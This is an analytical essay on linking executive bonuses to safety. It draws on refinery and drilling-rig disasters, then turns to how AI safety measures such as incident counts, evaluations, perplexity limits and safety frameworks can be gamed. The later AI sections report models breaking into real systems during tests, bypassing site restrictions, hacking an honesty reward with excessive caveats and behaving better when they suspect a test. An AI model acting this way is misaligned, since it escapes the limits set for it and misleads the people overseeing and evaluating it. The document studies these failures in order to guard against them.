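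Amazon has relied less on bonuses than Microsoft to pay its top executives. It has traditionally given them a modest salary and restricted stock that vests over time, with no annual performance bonus. When Andy Jassy became chief executive in 2021, he received stock worth about $212 million, vesting over ten years. Amazon has argued that rewarding a few specific goals encourages executives to pursue them at the expense of long-term results, a concern similar to Goodhart's law. But its approach ties executives' pay to performance only through the share price, which reflects only the harm that Amazon itself pays for.

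In 2022, Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave several senior executives the chance to earn up to $2 million a year for their contribution to social and environmental goals. Alphabet did not mention AI safety when it announced the plan, but a board could add an AI safety goal to this kind of bonus without redesigning the rest of the pay package. Most of the money at stake for Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was in stock awards that depended partly on how the company's shareholder returns compared with those of other large companies.

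Meta, then called Facebook, tried a broader goal in 2019, when it told staff that their bonuses would depend partly on progress with the major social issues facing the internet and the company. A goal that broad leaves whoever scores it a lot of freedom. In 2025 Meta raised its top executives' target bonuses from 75% of salary to 200%, which increased the amount that a safety goal could affect. The increase did not apply to Mark Zuckerberg, who has the most power over what Meta releases because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes. He takes a salary of $1 and no bonus, so a bonus goal cannot influence him.

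### What shareholders have asked for

Microsoft's shareholders have pressed the company on AI, but mostly by asking for information. At the December 2025 meeting they voted on six shareholder proposals, and none of the titles mentioned pay. Microsoft (2025) published the results:

| Shareholder proposal, 2025 | Votes for | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Data operations in human rights hotspots | 1.41 billion | 27.48% |
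| Human rights due diligence | 1.34 billion | 26.34% |
| Oversight of AI data usage | 684 million | 13.36% |
| AI tools for oil and gas production | 448 million | 8.75% |
| Censorship risks in its European security programme | 40 million | 0.79% |
| Censorship risks in generative AI | 36 million | 0.69% |

On the 2024 ballot, shareholders proposed reports on AI misinformation, the sourcing of AI training data and weapons development, among other subjects. Again, none of the six proposals' titles concerned pay.

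At the same 2025 meeting, 91.94% of votes supported the executives' pay. That is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the security goal, because they could only approve or reject the whole package. An investor who wanted security to count for ten times as much would have to file a proposal.

The votes on human rights suggest that a well-supported pay proposal could win more than a quarter of the vote, though investors who want a report won't necessarily want the board's pay formula rewritten. Shareholders refiled the due diligence proposal in 2026, asking Microsoft to examine whether customers such as military bodies misuse its AI and cloud services. Its backers held more than $300 million of shares, almost four times as much as the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026)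 lists the shareholder vote for December 8.

The SEC is moving to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, but Microsoft has agreed to preserve investors' right to make them through 2027 (Holloway 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Microsoft is therefore a practical place to test support for a stronger link between pay and safety, since investors may find it harder to file such proposals at other companies.

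### Most AI goals reward adoption

The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer found in 2026 that only 2.6% of companies included AI goals in executive pay, and that most of these goals rewarded AI adoption. Firms that run such surveys also sell advice on designing pay plans, so they benefit if boards believe AI goals are becoming normal. The low figure is easier to believe because it runs against that interest.

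Microsoft's scorecard has the same emphasis, with figures for how widely people use its AI but none for how safe it is. In the category where Nadella scored 160%, the directors credited him with more than 100 million monthly users of the company's Copilot AI apps and more than 70,000 customers for a service that helps businesses build AI applications. They listed responsible AI under culture, as part of his leadership on public policy, alongside recycling and clean water.

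Copying the security goal would not be enough to correct this, because security is easier to measure than most of the other risks of AI. Researchers give software flaws public reference numbers and rate their severity, and a company can count how many it fixed on time. Attackers also keep testing the defences, and they succeed often enough for a board to learn from the breaches. After the Storm-0558 attack, Microsoft could list its signing keys, move them to better-protected hardware and report what proportion it had moved.

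A developer has no complete list of the ways a model might help someone build a weapon, deceive the people testing it or act against its instructions. A model trained to refuse one dangerous request may still answer the same request in different words. It can also do harm without any attacker, for example by giving bad medical advice to someone who trusts it, and the developer may never hear about it.

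## Choosing what to measure: evidence from oil and mining

Oil and mining companies have long tied part of their managers' pay to safety. Their workers fall, strain their backs and crash company cars often enough for a pay committee to compare one year with the next. The industries' most serious mistake was to treat a low injury rate as a sign that a site was unlikely to explode.

### Personal safety and process safety

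Personal safety concerns accidents that usually hurt one person at a time, such as falls, burns and car crashes. Process safety means keeping a dangerous industrial process under control, so that a refinery doesn't leak flammable vapour and a well doesn't blow out. It is different from a safety process measure, such as the share of alarms that staff test on time. A count of leaks, for example, concerns process safety but measures an outcome.

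US companies usually track personal safety with the recordable injury rate. This is the number of work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked (roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, sets the standard definition, which leaves out deaths.

A site can improve its injury rate while its process safety gets worse, because the two depend on different work. Gloves, handrails and driving lessons prevent injuries but don't stop a pipe from corroding. A corroding pipe injures nobody until it bursts, and a manager who delays replacing it saves money immediately.

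Suppose a refinery cuts its injuries from 40 to 30 a year, while neglected maintenance raises its yearly chance of an explosion from 1% to 2%. The refinery still has a 98% chance of getting through the year without an explosion, so its managers will probably collect a safety bonus for reducing injuries even though the site became more dangerous.

Companies have sensible reasons for counting injuries. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel noted that the law requires companies to report injury figures and that oil companies compare their figures with one another's. Driving accidents also caused 70% of the deaths among BP's employees and contractors in 2003. The panel criticised BP for concentrating on injuries almost to the exclusion of process safety,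 not for trying to prevent them.

### What the bonuses counted at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a processing unit at the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Early that afternoon the liquid was 158 feet high, but the control room's display showed 7.9 feet. Liquid escaped through relief valves and a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170.

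Managers had known before the restart that the tower's level gauge was faulty. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that in more than three quarters of the unit's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range and operators had not reported it.

The refinery's bonus plan put 50% of the weight on "cost leadership" and 10% on safety. In 2003 and 2004 its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, so a death did not affect the score. Managers also had individual performance contracts that covered deaths and vehicle accidents. Health, safety and environmental goals usually made up less than 20% of those contracts, and none concerned process safety.

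In July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate. But leaks and other escapes of hazardous material had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase of 52%. If leaks happen independently, chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 400 by about 20, so luck is a poor explanation for a rise of 208. Explosions were too rare for BP to estimate their risk by counting them, but leaks happened more than once a day. BP recorded the leaks but didn't manage them or pay anyone to reduce them.

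Leak counts have weaknesses too. They can rise because staff report leaks more consistently, and a drip counts the same as a gas cloud unless someone weights the leaks by size.

The refinery also tracked whether staff had finished the tasks that process safety reviews called for. They had closed 95% of these in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager pointed out that the figure had fallen since BP took it out of the bonus formula in 2003. That suggests staff did more of the work when their bonuses depended on it, but other things changed in those years, including a new goal of spending less on maintenance. The 95% may also overstate how well the work was done, because staff could earn the bonus by closing tasks badly, and the CSB found that they tended to tick off safety procedures and then forget the risk.

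Three workers died at BP's Texas City refinery in 2004, two of them in a process safety accident. Senior executives considered intervening further but held back because the injury rate had improved. BP also raised the site's bonus scores.

People at the refinery understood the danger better. Its safety plan for 2005, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Consultants who had surveyed and interviewed staff a few months earlier concluded that managers watched injuries closely because injuries counted for or against them immediately, while the consequences of skimping on maintenance might come later, "on someone else's watch".

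The bonus plan was one influence among many. The CSB also criticised the training and staffing, and BP's decision to put occupied trailers close to the unit. The refinery's manager also didn't control his own budget. In late 2004 the executives above him asked for a 25% cut for 2005, and he persuaded them to restore less than half of it. If BP had put a process safety goal only in his bonus, it would have penalised him for a budget that other people set. The executives who set the budget needed the same goal in their bonuses.

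A board also needs to be careful whom it asks. The Baker panel surveyed BP's five US refineries after the explosion, asking whether management put a high priority on process safety "through actions and not just empty slogans". These are the shares who disagreed:

| Refinery | Operators | Operations managers |
|---|---|---|
| Toledo | 54% | 12% |
| Texas City | 29% | 6% |
| Carson | 17% | 0% |
| Whiting | 16% | 4% |
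| Cherry Point | 12% | 5% |

Operators were more critical than their managers at every site. A board could use an anonymous survey like this one to check what managers report, although staff might answer less frankly if their own bonuses depended on the results.

The CSB recommended that BP use both leading indicators, which warn of trouble (such as overdue inspections), and lagging indicators, which record it after it happens (such as leaks). CSB (2013) accepted that BP was now reporting both kinds to senior executives and using them to manage its refining business. BP's next major disaster, in 2010, had happened in a different part of the company, at a well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico.

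### Transocean's "best year"

The rig at that well, the Deepwater Horizon, belonged to the drilling contractor Transocean. The rig caught fire and exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its next proxy statement, Transocean told shareholders that it had recorded "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Five executives received $898,282 in bonuses for the year, according to Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011).

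The SEC asked for the basis of the claim, and Transocean (2011) replied with a draft of a fuller disclosure. Safety made up 25% of the executives' bonus, split equally between an injury rate and a "potential severity" rate. The compensation committee could override the result, and it did so three years running:

| Year | Injuries per 200,000 hours | Transocean deaths | Committee's decision | Bonus paid, as share of target |
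|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 2 | Nothing for safety | 87.4% on average |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 4 | No bonus at all | 0% |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 9 | Nothing for the injury rate | 44.8% |

The injury rate improved every year while the number of deaths rose. Unlike OSHA's rate, Transocean's included deaths, but each counted as one incident, the same as a cut that needed stitches. Transocean's crews worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 150 incidents. The nine deaths were only 6% of those incidents, and without the deaths the rate would have been about 0.70.

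The severity rate was a better idea because it scored each incident by how badly it could have hurt someone. A heavy tool that fell and narrowly missed a worker could count as much as one that killed him. But the scale ran from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death, so thirty minor first-aid cases counted as much as one death, and there was no higher score for an event that could kill everyone aboard. At 30 points each, nine deaths would account for only 270 of the fleet's 7,133 points. One rig had a rate of 677.7, but the fleet average was 35.4, better than the target of 38. The managers responsible for each rig assigned its scores, subject to company review.

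The formula set the executives' safety payout at 115% of target. Steven Newman, the chief executive, recommended paying nothing for the injury rate. The committee agreed but left the severity result unchanged, so the executives still received 67.4% of target for safety. The override would have cost Newman about $107,000 on a full year at his $900,000 salary, with a target bonus of 100% of salary. In February 2011 the committee raised his salary by $200,000.

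Transocean missed its financial target and its target for the cost of new rigs so badly that its executives earned nothing for either. Their whole bonus came from safety, which contributed about 17 of the 44.8 percentage points, and from installing new business software, which contributed about 28. The executives later gave the safety part to a fund for the victims' families.

The executives lost their whole bonus after four deaths in 2009 but half of the safety part after nine deaths in 2010, which looks odd. The committee explained its 2009 decision by saying that the deaths had come close together in four different regions. Deaths in four places may well be better evidence of carelessness across a company than one accident on one rig. But a board worried about catastrophes has to care about the single accident, because a catastrophe will usually take that form.

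Transocean had also said that it cancelled the 2009 bonuses partly to give executives more reason to prevent fatal accidents. The Deepwater Horizon exploded soon afterwards. One case can't show that such penalties are useless, but a large penalty is unlikely to help if the executive doesn't know which rig is unsafe.

### What moves managers

In *Do incentives work?*, the sociologists Maslen and Hopkins studied how much bonuses matter to the people who receive them. They interviewed managers, observed them at work and read company documents at 11 oil and gas, petrochemical, pipeline and mining companies. They found discomfort with the idea that money might affect a safety decision. They concluded that bonuses did change managers' priorities, though only partly because of the money. Managers also wanted approval and recognition that their contribution was valuable. In *Paying Bonuses for Safety*,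 Maslen and Hopkins (2014) add the need to belong to these motives.

If that is right, the break-even formula understates what a safety bonus can do. The hypothetical head of product might mind failing a safety goal in front of the board far more than losing the $75,000. But the same would be true of her revenue goal, which has more than three times the weight, and those weights give her a fairly clear idea of what will earn the board's approval.

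The study's interviews can't establish how large the effect is, because people don't always know why they made a decision and their answers don't show whether companies with better bonus plans had fewer accidents. Maslen and Hopkins argue only that if a company uses bonuses to reward financial results, it must reward the prevention of major accidents in the same way. A company that paid only salaries would have less of an imbalance to correct.

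They propose four ways of directing pay at rare disasters:

- pay bonuses some years late, so that executives still have money at stake when problems surface
- develop indicators of how well the company controls its major hazards, and base pay on them
- judge senior managers on the parts of their own jobs that affect those hazards
- reward people who report things that could end in disaster

Deferral has mostly been tested in banking. The other three are relevant to what went wrong at Texas City. An indicator based on leaks would have shown the decline in safety that the injury rate concealed. Judging senior managers on how they did their own jobs would have covered the executives who cut the refinery's budget, even though they didn't operate its equipment. An operator who stood to gain from reporting the faulty startups might have reported them.

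The indicators are the hardest of these to get right, because a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it (Goodhart's law). Judging each job separately avoids relying on one number, but leaves more to the scorer's judgement.

### What a death costs an executive

Boards usually cut executives' pay only slightly after a worker dies. PIRC, a British firm that advises investors, studied a group of large UK-listed companies that had at least one workplace death over four reporting years. The Independent reported that the highest-paid director, usually the chief executive, lost an average of £33,628 in bonus in years with deaths. It called this little more than small change for the head of one of Britain's 100 largest listed companies.

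Guerdon Associates' *It has been a bad year for fatalities* (2023) found 17 disclosed cases of workplace deaths among Australia's 300 largest listed companies. Three companies said they weren't accountable. Ten of the other 14 cut executives' annual bonuses, by between 5% and 32.5%, and none cancelled a whole bonus. Guerdon Associates' *Are executive pay outcomes sufficiently impacted by fatalities?* (2025) looked at the 100 largest companies over two years. Nine had disclosed deaths and changed executives' pay in response, with cuts of 10% to 30%, most often 10%.

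Some of these companies used a zero-fatality gate. If anyone dies, executives lose the safety part of their bonus but keep the rest, whereas some other gates block the whole award. The advantage is that nobody has to decide, under pressure from colleagues, whether a particular death deserves a penalty.

The weakness of a gate is that it penalises only the first death. If someone dies in January, executives have no safety bonus left to lose for the rest of the year. Boards can use their discretion to fix this, but they often don't. One company with five deaths made the same 10% cut as companies with one. A gate also makes it more important to define which deaths count. The companies that denied responsibility in 2023 included one whose employee died in a traffic accident that wasn't the employee's fault and one where a contractor ran the site. Both may have been right, but executives with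 a bonus at stake will want to deny responsibility more often.

Cleanaway, an Australian waste company, had seven deaths in four years. Its board consulted investors and then cut bonuses in 2025, which cost its chief executive 500,000 Australian dollars, according to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Should executives receive any bonuses if a workplace death has occurred?* (2025). The cut also reflected the financial impact of a fire at one of its facilities, so it may have been smaller for the deaths alone.

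Guerdon Associates, who advise companies on pay, suggest concentrating the penalty for a death on the executives most directly accountable. They would cut those executives' bonuses by 20% to 50% if the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent the death, and by up to 100% if someone could have foreseen and prevented it. They would also hold back the bonuses until an investigation is complete. Concentrating the penalty would give executives more reason to attend to the hazards in their own areas than a 10% cut for everyone. But it could also give them a strong reason to influence the investigation, so the board would need investigators who don't report to anyone with a bonus at stake.

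### Whether safety-linked pay prevents injuries

There is little direct evidence that paying executives for safety makes workplaces safer. *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders phase 1 report*, from SafeWork NSW, the workplace safety regulator in New South Wales, followed a sample of Australia's 200 largest listed companies over several years. Companies that considered safety in setting executive pay tended to show more commitment to safety and have better safety results. But so did companies whose boards had a committee on corporate social responsibility. Directors who care about safety may set up the committee, change the pay plan and spend more on equipment, in which case the better results could come mostly from the equipment.

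The bias can also run the other way, because companies with dangerous work have more reason to adopt safety-linked pay. Suppose such pay reduces injuries by 10%. Mining companies adopt it and their injury rate falls from 4.0 to 3.6, while software companies don't adopt it and their rate stays at 0.5. Someone who compared the two groups would find an injury rate about seven times as high at the companies with safety-linked pay.

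Comparing each company with its own past removes that problem but creates another. A board is most likely to add a safety goal after an unusually bad year, and such a year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the board does. A convincing study would compare companies that adopted safety-linked pay with companies that had equally bad years but didn't adopt it. It would also count harms that are hard to hide, such as deaths, because a bonus may reduce reported injuries without reducing actual ones.

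Economists have better evidence on the pressures that a safety bonus has to overcome. A team led by Kerwin Charles of Yale studied US mines, where higher mineral prices give managers a reason to produce more. When the price of a mine's mineral rose by 1%, serious injuries and deaths rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%, according to Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says*. If that ratio held for larger changes, a 50% rise in price would mean about 7.5% more serious injuries and deaths. A single mine generally has little influence over its mineral's price, so this result is less open to the selection problem than a comparison of pay plans.

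The team also found that injuries fell at a mine when a sister mine, producing a different mineral, was doing well. Extra money seems to have made mines safer when it didn't come with a reason to hurry, so a lack of money can't fully explain the extra injuries in a boom. Stopping for repairs or training costs more when each day's output is worth more, so a safety bonus of a fixed size does the least to slow people down when the pressure to produce is greatest.

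### When people stop reporting injuries

A company learns about most minor injuries from the people who have them. If a bonus depends on the injury count, workers can protect the bonus by keeping quiet, and colleagues who share it may urge them to. Executives can encourage this without telling anyone to hide an injury, just by making it known how much they want a low count.

Transocean missed its 2010 injury target by two or three incidents out of about 150, so it could have met the target by leaving a few sprains unreported. Under the company's pay plan, about 17 fewer incidents would have raised the payout for the injury rate from 95% to 150% of the target payout. Nobody has shown that Transocean's staff hid injuries to reach the injury target.

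The bonus plan at Texas City counted injuries, and the site's 2005 safety plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. An earlier internal investigation of a fire there had warned that the incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes. Fear of blame probably mattered too, since staff told consultants that they felt blamed when they were hurt.

US regulators have warned employers for years about incentives that discourage workers from reporting injuries. In 2012 Richard Fairfax, then a senior OSHA official, wrote that the agency could not condone incentive programmes that encourage discrimination against workers who report injuries. A rule that took effect at the end of 2016 prohibited employers from discouraging reports. In 2018 OSHA clarified that employers may still reward low injury rates if they take adequate precautions to keep people reporting,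 such as also rewarding workers who identify hazards. These rules protect workers who report injuries, but they don't prevent a board from tying its chief executive's pay to the injury rate.

In an article for SHRM, an association of human resources managers, Juliet Fitzpatrick (2018) recommended rewarding actions such as reporting near misses and completing safety training. She also suggested asking staff anonymously whether the incentive puts them off reporting. She offered a useful test of a reward's size, which is whether people would still report an injury if it meant losing the reward. Most people would give up a pizza party for their department, but they might hesitate to give up their annual bonus.

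Outside records offer another check. PIRC compared the annual reports of large UK companies with data from the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator. It found that companies routinely under-reported injuries and deaths to investors (Jessop, 2022, *UK companies under-reporting workplace injuries to investors*). A compensation committee can make the same comparison before it approves a bonus. It can also compare minor injuries with serious ones, which are harder to conceal. If minor injuries fall sharply while serious ones don't, under-reporting is one possible reason.

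Paying for reports reverses the incentive to keep quiet, but the committee still has to look at what people are reporting. In 2004, staff at Texas City filed 48,000 safety observations under a new programme that focused on individual workers' behaviour and did not typically examine process safety. A bonus based on the number of observations would have been large a few months before the explosion.

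## Checking whether an AI safety measure can be gamed

The bonus plan at the Texas City refinery was based on injury counts, and managers there let leaks increase. An AI developer could make the same mistake with almost any safety measure. Its staff have limited time, so a bonus for one kind of safety work can draw them away from more important safety work.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. In the simplest case the pay formula is:

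pay = β + α × x

β is a fixed salary, x is the measured result and α is the bonus for each unit of that result. The measured result depends partly on her effort and partly on luck. She chooses how to spend her effort by weighing the pay she expects against how hard she finds the work.

A higher α makes her work harder on the measured task. But if both tasks draw on the same hours, each hour she spends on the unmeasured task now costs her a bonus. With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus rate for the employer is:

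α = (B₁ − k × B₂) ÷ (1 + R)

B₁ is what the employer gains from one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. k is how much effort the employee takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit she adds to the measured one. R increases with her dislike of risk and with the amount of luck in the measure. Luck therefore makes the best bonus smaller, but only the numerator can make it zero or negative.

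Suppose a safety team has ten units of effort to divide between running listed tests, such as checking that a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests, and searching for failures that nobody has listed yet. Each unit of effort adds 1 unit of safety if spent on listed tests and 3 if spent on searching.

| Situation | Effort on listed tests | Effort on searching | Safety gained |
|---|---|---|---|
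| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| Bonus on listed tests | 9 | 1 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Same bonus, team works 2 extra units | 9 | 3 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Same bonus, team works 3 extra units | 9 | 4 | 9 + 12 = 21 |

In the second row, the team completes 80% more listed tests, but the company gets 40% less safety. A compensation committee that sees only the number of tests will think the bonus worked.

The formula explains why. Every extra unit of testing came out of searching, so k is 1 and the top line is 1 − 3, or −2. The employer would ideally charge the team for running tests, but the team could then simply run fewer, so the practical answer is no bonus. The bonus helps only if k is below a third. That is the case in the last row, where the team added four units of testing and gave up one unit of searching. (On these numbers the team should do nothing but search, which would yield 30. In practice,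 searching brings smaller returns as the team does more of it, and old faults come back, so a developer needs both.)

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, and people can freely shift effort between tasks, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That seems true of many safety researchers, but less likely for an executive who also has launch and revenue targets.

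In the model, an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by rewarding competing tasks less. Because 35% of the hypothetical head of product's bonus depends on launches, the board could instead reduce that percentage, so that she would lose less money by being cautious. This wouldn't require measuring safety, but the board can't weaken the incentive from shares she already owns in the same way.

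The employer can also give the measurable work to one person with a strong bonus and the rest to another with a weak one. The model is a rough guide here because it best describes pay over a month to a year for results that build up steadily, and a catastrophe is not that kind of result.

Before putting any measure in a bonus plan, a board should look for the easiest way to improve the number without making the models safer. It could ask the staff who produce the number to spend a week trying. It should then ask which records would show that someone had done this. AI developers have several candidate measures, and recent events have exposed weaknesses in most of them.

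### Incidents

A count of incidents has the advantage of measuring things that actually went wrong. But a developer finds many of its incidents by looking for them, so the count depends on how hard the developer looks.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. It began the search because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, the search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

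Suppose the head of product had worked there, with a $75,000 safety bonus that fell by $15,000 for every reported incident. The first search would have reduced her bonus by $45,000, and the preparations for METR would have reduced it by another $15,000. If nobody had looked for incidents, she would have received the full $75,000.

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described models taking actions such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, told the government agencies involved and published the cases as part of an effort to report on its models more often. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) adds that the company also cut off live web access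 for its internal evaluations. A bonus based on the number of reported incidents would have punished this disclosure, just as bonuses for low injury counts can discourage workers from reporting injuries.

A committee can spot some of this by asking how much the company searched for incidents as well as how many it found. A lower count is good news if the company searched more, but it is almost no evidence of improvement if the company searched less. The committee could also ask who found each incident. An executive would have a reason to search if she lost pay for incidents that outsiders discovered first, or that staff knew about and kept quiet, but not for those the company found and reported itself.

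Even with that rule, people would argue about who was to blame. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an incident with Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026, but the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The four break-ins happened in tests built by an outside partner, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the tests connected to the internet.

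### Evaluation scores

Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves. They are attractive for a bonus plan because they produce plenty of numbers and can reveal a dangerous tendency before anyone gets hurt.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. AI staff could do something similar, even unintentionally, by training a model on the test questions or very similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* criticises a widely quoted measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. In the range that mattered in 2025, one to four hours, the measure rested on 14 tasks whose topics were public, so a developer could raise its score by accident. If the 14 tasks are weighted equally, one extra success raises the pass rate by about seven percentage points.

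A model can also distort the scores, without any help from staff, by behaving differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, according to an explanation quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The model had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency. Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, according to Upstox. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it was hiding important problems, because the company also studied the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot deployments.

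That may be right, but a bonus shouldn't depend on it. The problem will probably grow. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects models to become more aware of tests and current methods of auditing models to become less reliable. If a board sets a three-year goal based on today's tests, the score could rise because the models have become better at recognising those tests.

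Training can make this worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, the model learned to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic noticed, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. If the team had been earning a bonus on the honesty score, the score would have risen without anyone on the team doing anything wrong, and going back three days would have cost them money.

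Some of these distortions can be detected. A board can ask how often a model mentions being in a test, and whether its behaviour changes when testers make the same scenario more realistic. It can also compare test results with behaviour in ordinary use. If a model's honesty score improves while its answers fill up with caveats, someone should read the answers to see whether the improvement is real. These checks can help a board decide whether to release a model, but they leave too much doubt to justify paying executives for each extra point on a test.

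### A yardstick that developers could worsen for free

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree to limit how capable their models become until people can better understand and monitor them. One measure he suggested was perplexity, or pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Perplexity measures capability, but a board might well want to pay executives for respecting such a limit.

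Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, found in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss is a useful research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. He argued that a developer could change its training methods to make the loss worse without making the model less capable, and that this would cost almost nothing, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

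*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model built never to use the letter Z. Perplexity depends on the probability that a model assigns to each piece of real text, and this model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. Its perplexity is therefore infinite, which makes it look incapable, yet it could still write excellent code. An auditor would notice this trick immediately but might miss a subtler one.

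Even honestly reported figures can mislead, because developers split text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Suppose two models both give the next word a 1 in 16 chance. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity for that word is 16. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a 1 in 4 chance, so its perplexity per token is 4. The second model looks much more capable, although both predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any limit.

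The loss also misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems and behaving well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's own scores for overall capability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported the numbers:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
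| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. As with the safety team, effort shifts to work the board can't measure when the board restricts only what it can.

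Kaplan works for a competitor of the company that made the proposal, but Anthropic's own Sonnet models show the same pattern of capability rising while loss stays almost constant. Larsen and colleagues agree that developers could game the measure but still favour the limit. They expect people to notice flagrant gaming and improve the rules. That is a reasonable hope for an industry standard that develops over years, but a bonus is harder to correct because the executive will already have the money.

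### The company's own safety framework

Many developers publish a framework that sets out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Paying executives to follow it is appealing because the company has already written the rules and a committee can check whether people followed them. However, the company can change the rules, and it decides when some of them apply.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the early versions, finding that a model had reached a certain level of dangerous capability could require costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that when Anthropic later rewrote the policy, one of its stated reasons was that this rule had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached that level. A bonus for compliance would have strengthened that incentive. Executives would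 have had to meet demanding requirements to earn the bonus if they declared the danger, but would have had to do nothing if they decided the evidence was inconclusive.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's stock-market listing, describes how the rules also became looser. In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical thresholds with descriptions, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. A year later SaferAI cut it to 1.7. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. An executive whose bonus depended on following the rules could have complied with every version and received the full amount each year.

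Those changes weren't necessarily gaming. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. According to the essay, GovAI largely accepted this and found that the company had not lowered any existing protections. But a compensation committee shouldn't have to decide whether a revision was sincere to set a bonus. It can score executives against the text in force at the start of the year and ask for a list of every change since. The people whose pay depends on compliance shouldn't draft the changes or decide whether a model has reached a danger level.

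The committee would need to see the test results themselves to detect reluctance to declare that a threshold has been crossed. It should get a second opinion when results repeatedly fall just below a threshold, or when a test is judged inconclusive and any other conclusion would have been expensive.

### Time to fix known faults

Repair times are easier to verify than most safety figures because each fault has a date it was reported and a date it was fixed.

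The easiest way for staff to improve a score for fixing faults on time is to reclassify late faults as false alarms. Suppose they report 100 faults and fix 60 within the 30-day limit, for a score of 60%. If they reclassify 30 of the 40 late ones, their score rises to 86% (60 out of 70), though they haven't repaired anything more. They could also downgrade serious faults to a category with a longer deadline. If the measure is the average time to repair, they could leave the hardest faults open indefinitely, since a fault enters the average only when someone closes it.

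Something like the false-alarm problem happened at Anthropic, apparently without any bonus to encourage it. In reinforcement learning, models practise on many set tasks, which Anthropic calls environments. Some environments have flaws that let the model earn its reward by cheating. In experiments, Anthropic found that training on such environments made a model much more willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged suspect environments for people to review. By spring 2026 flaws were appearing faster than staff could deal with them, and in some cases reviewers dismissed valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

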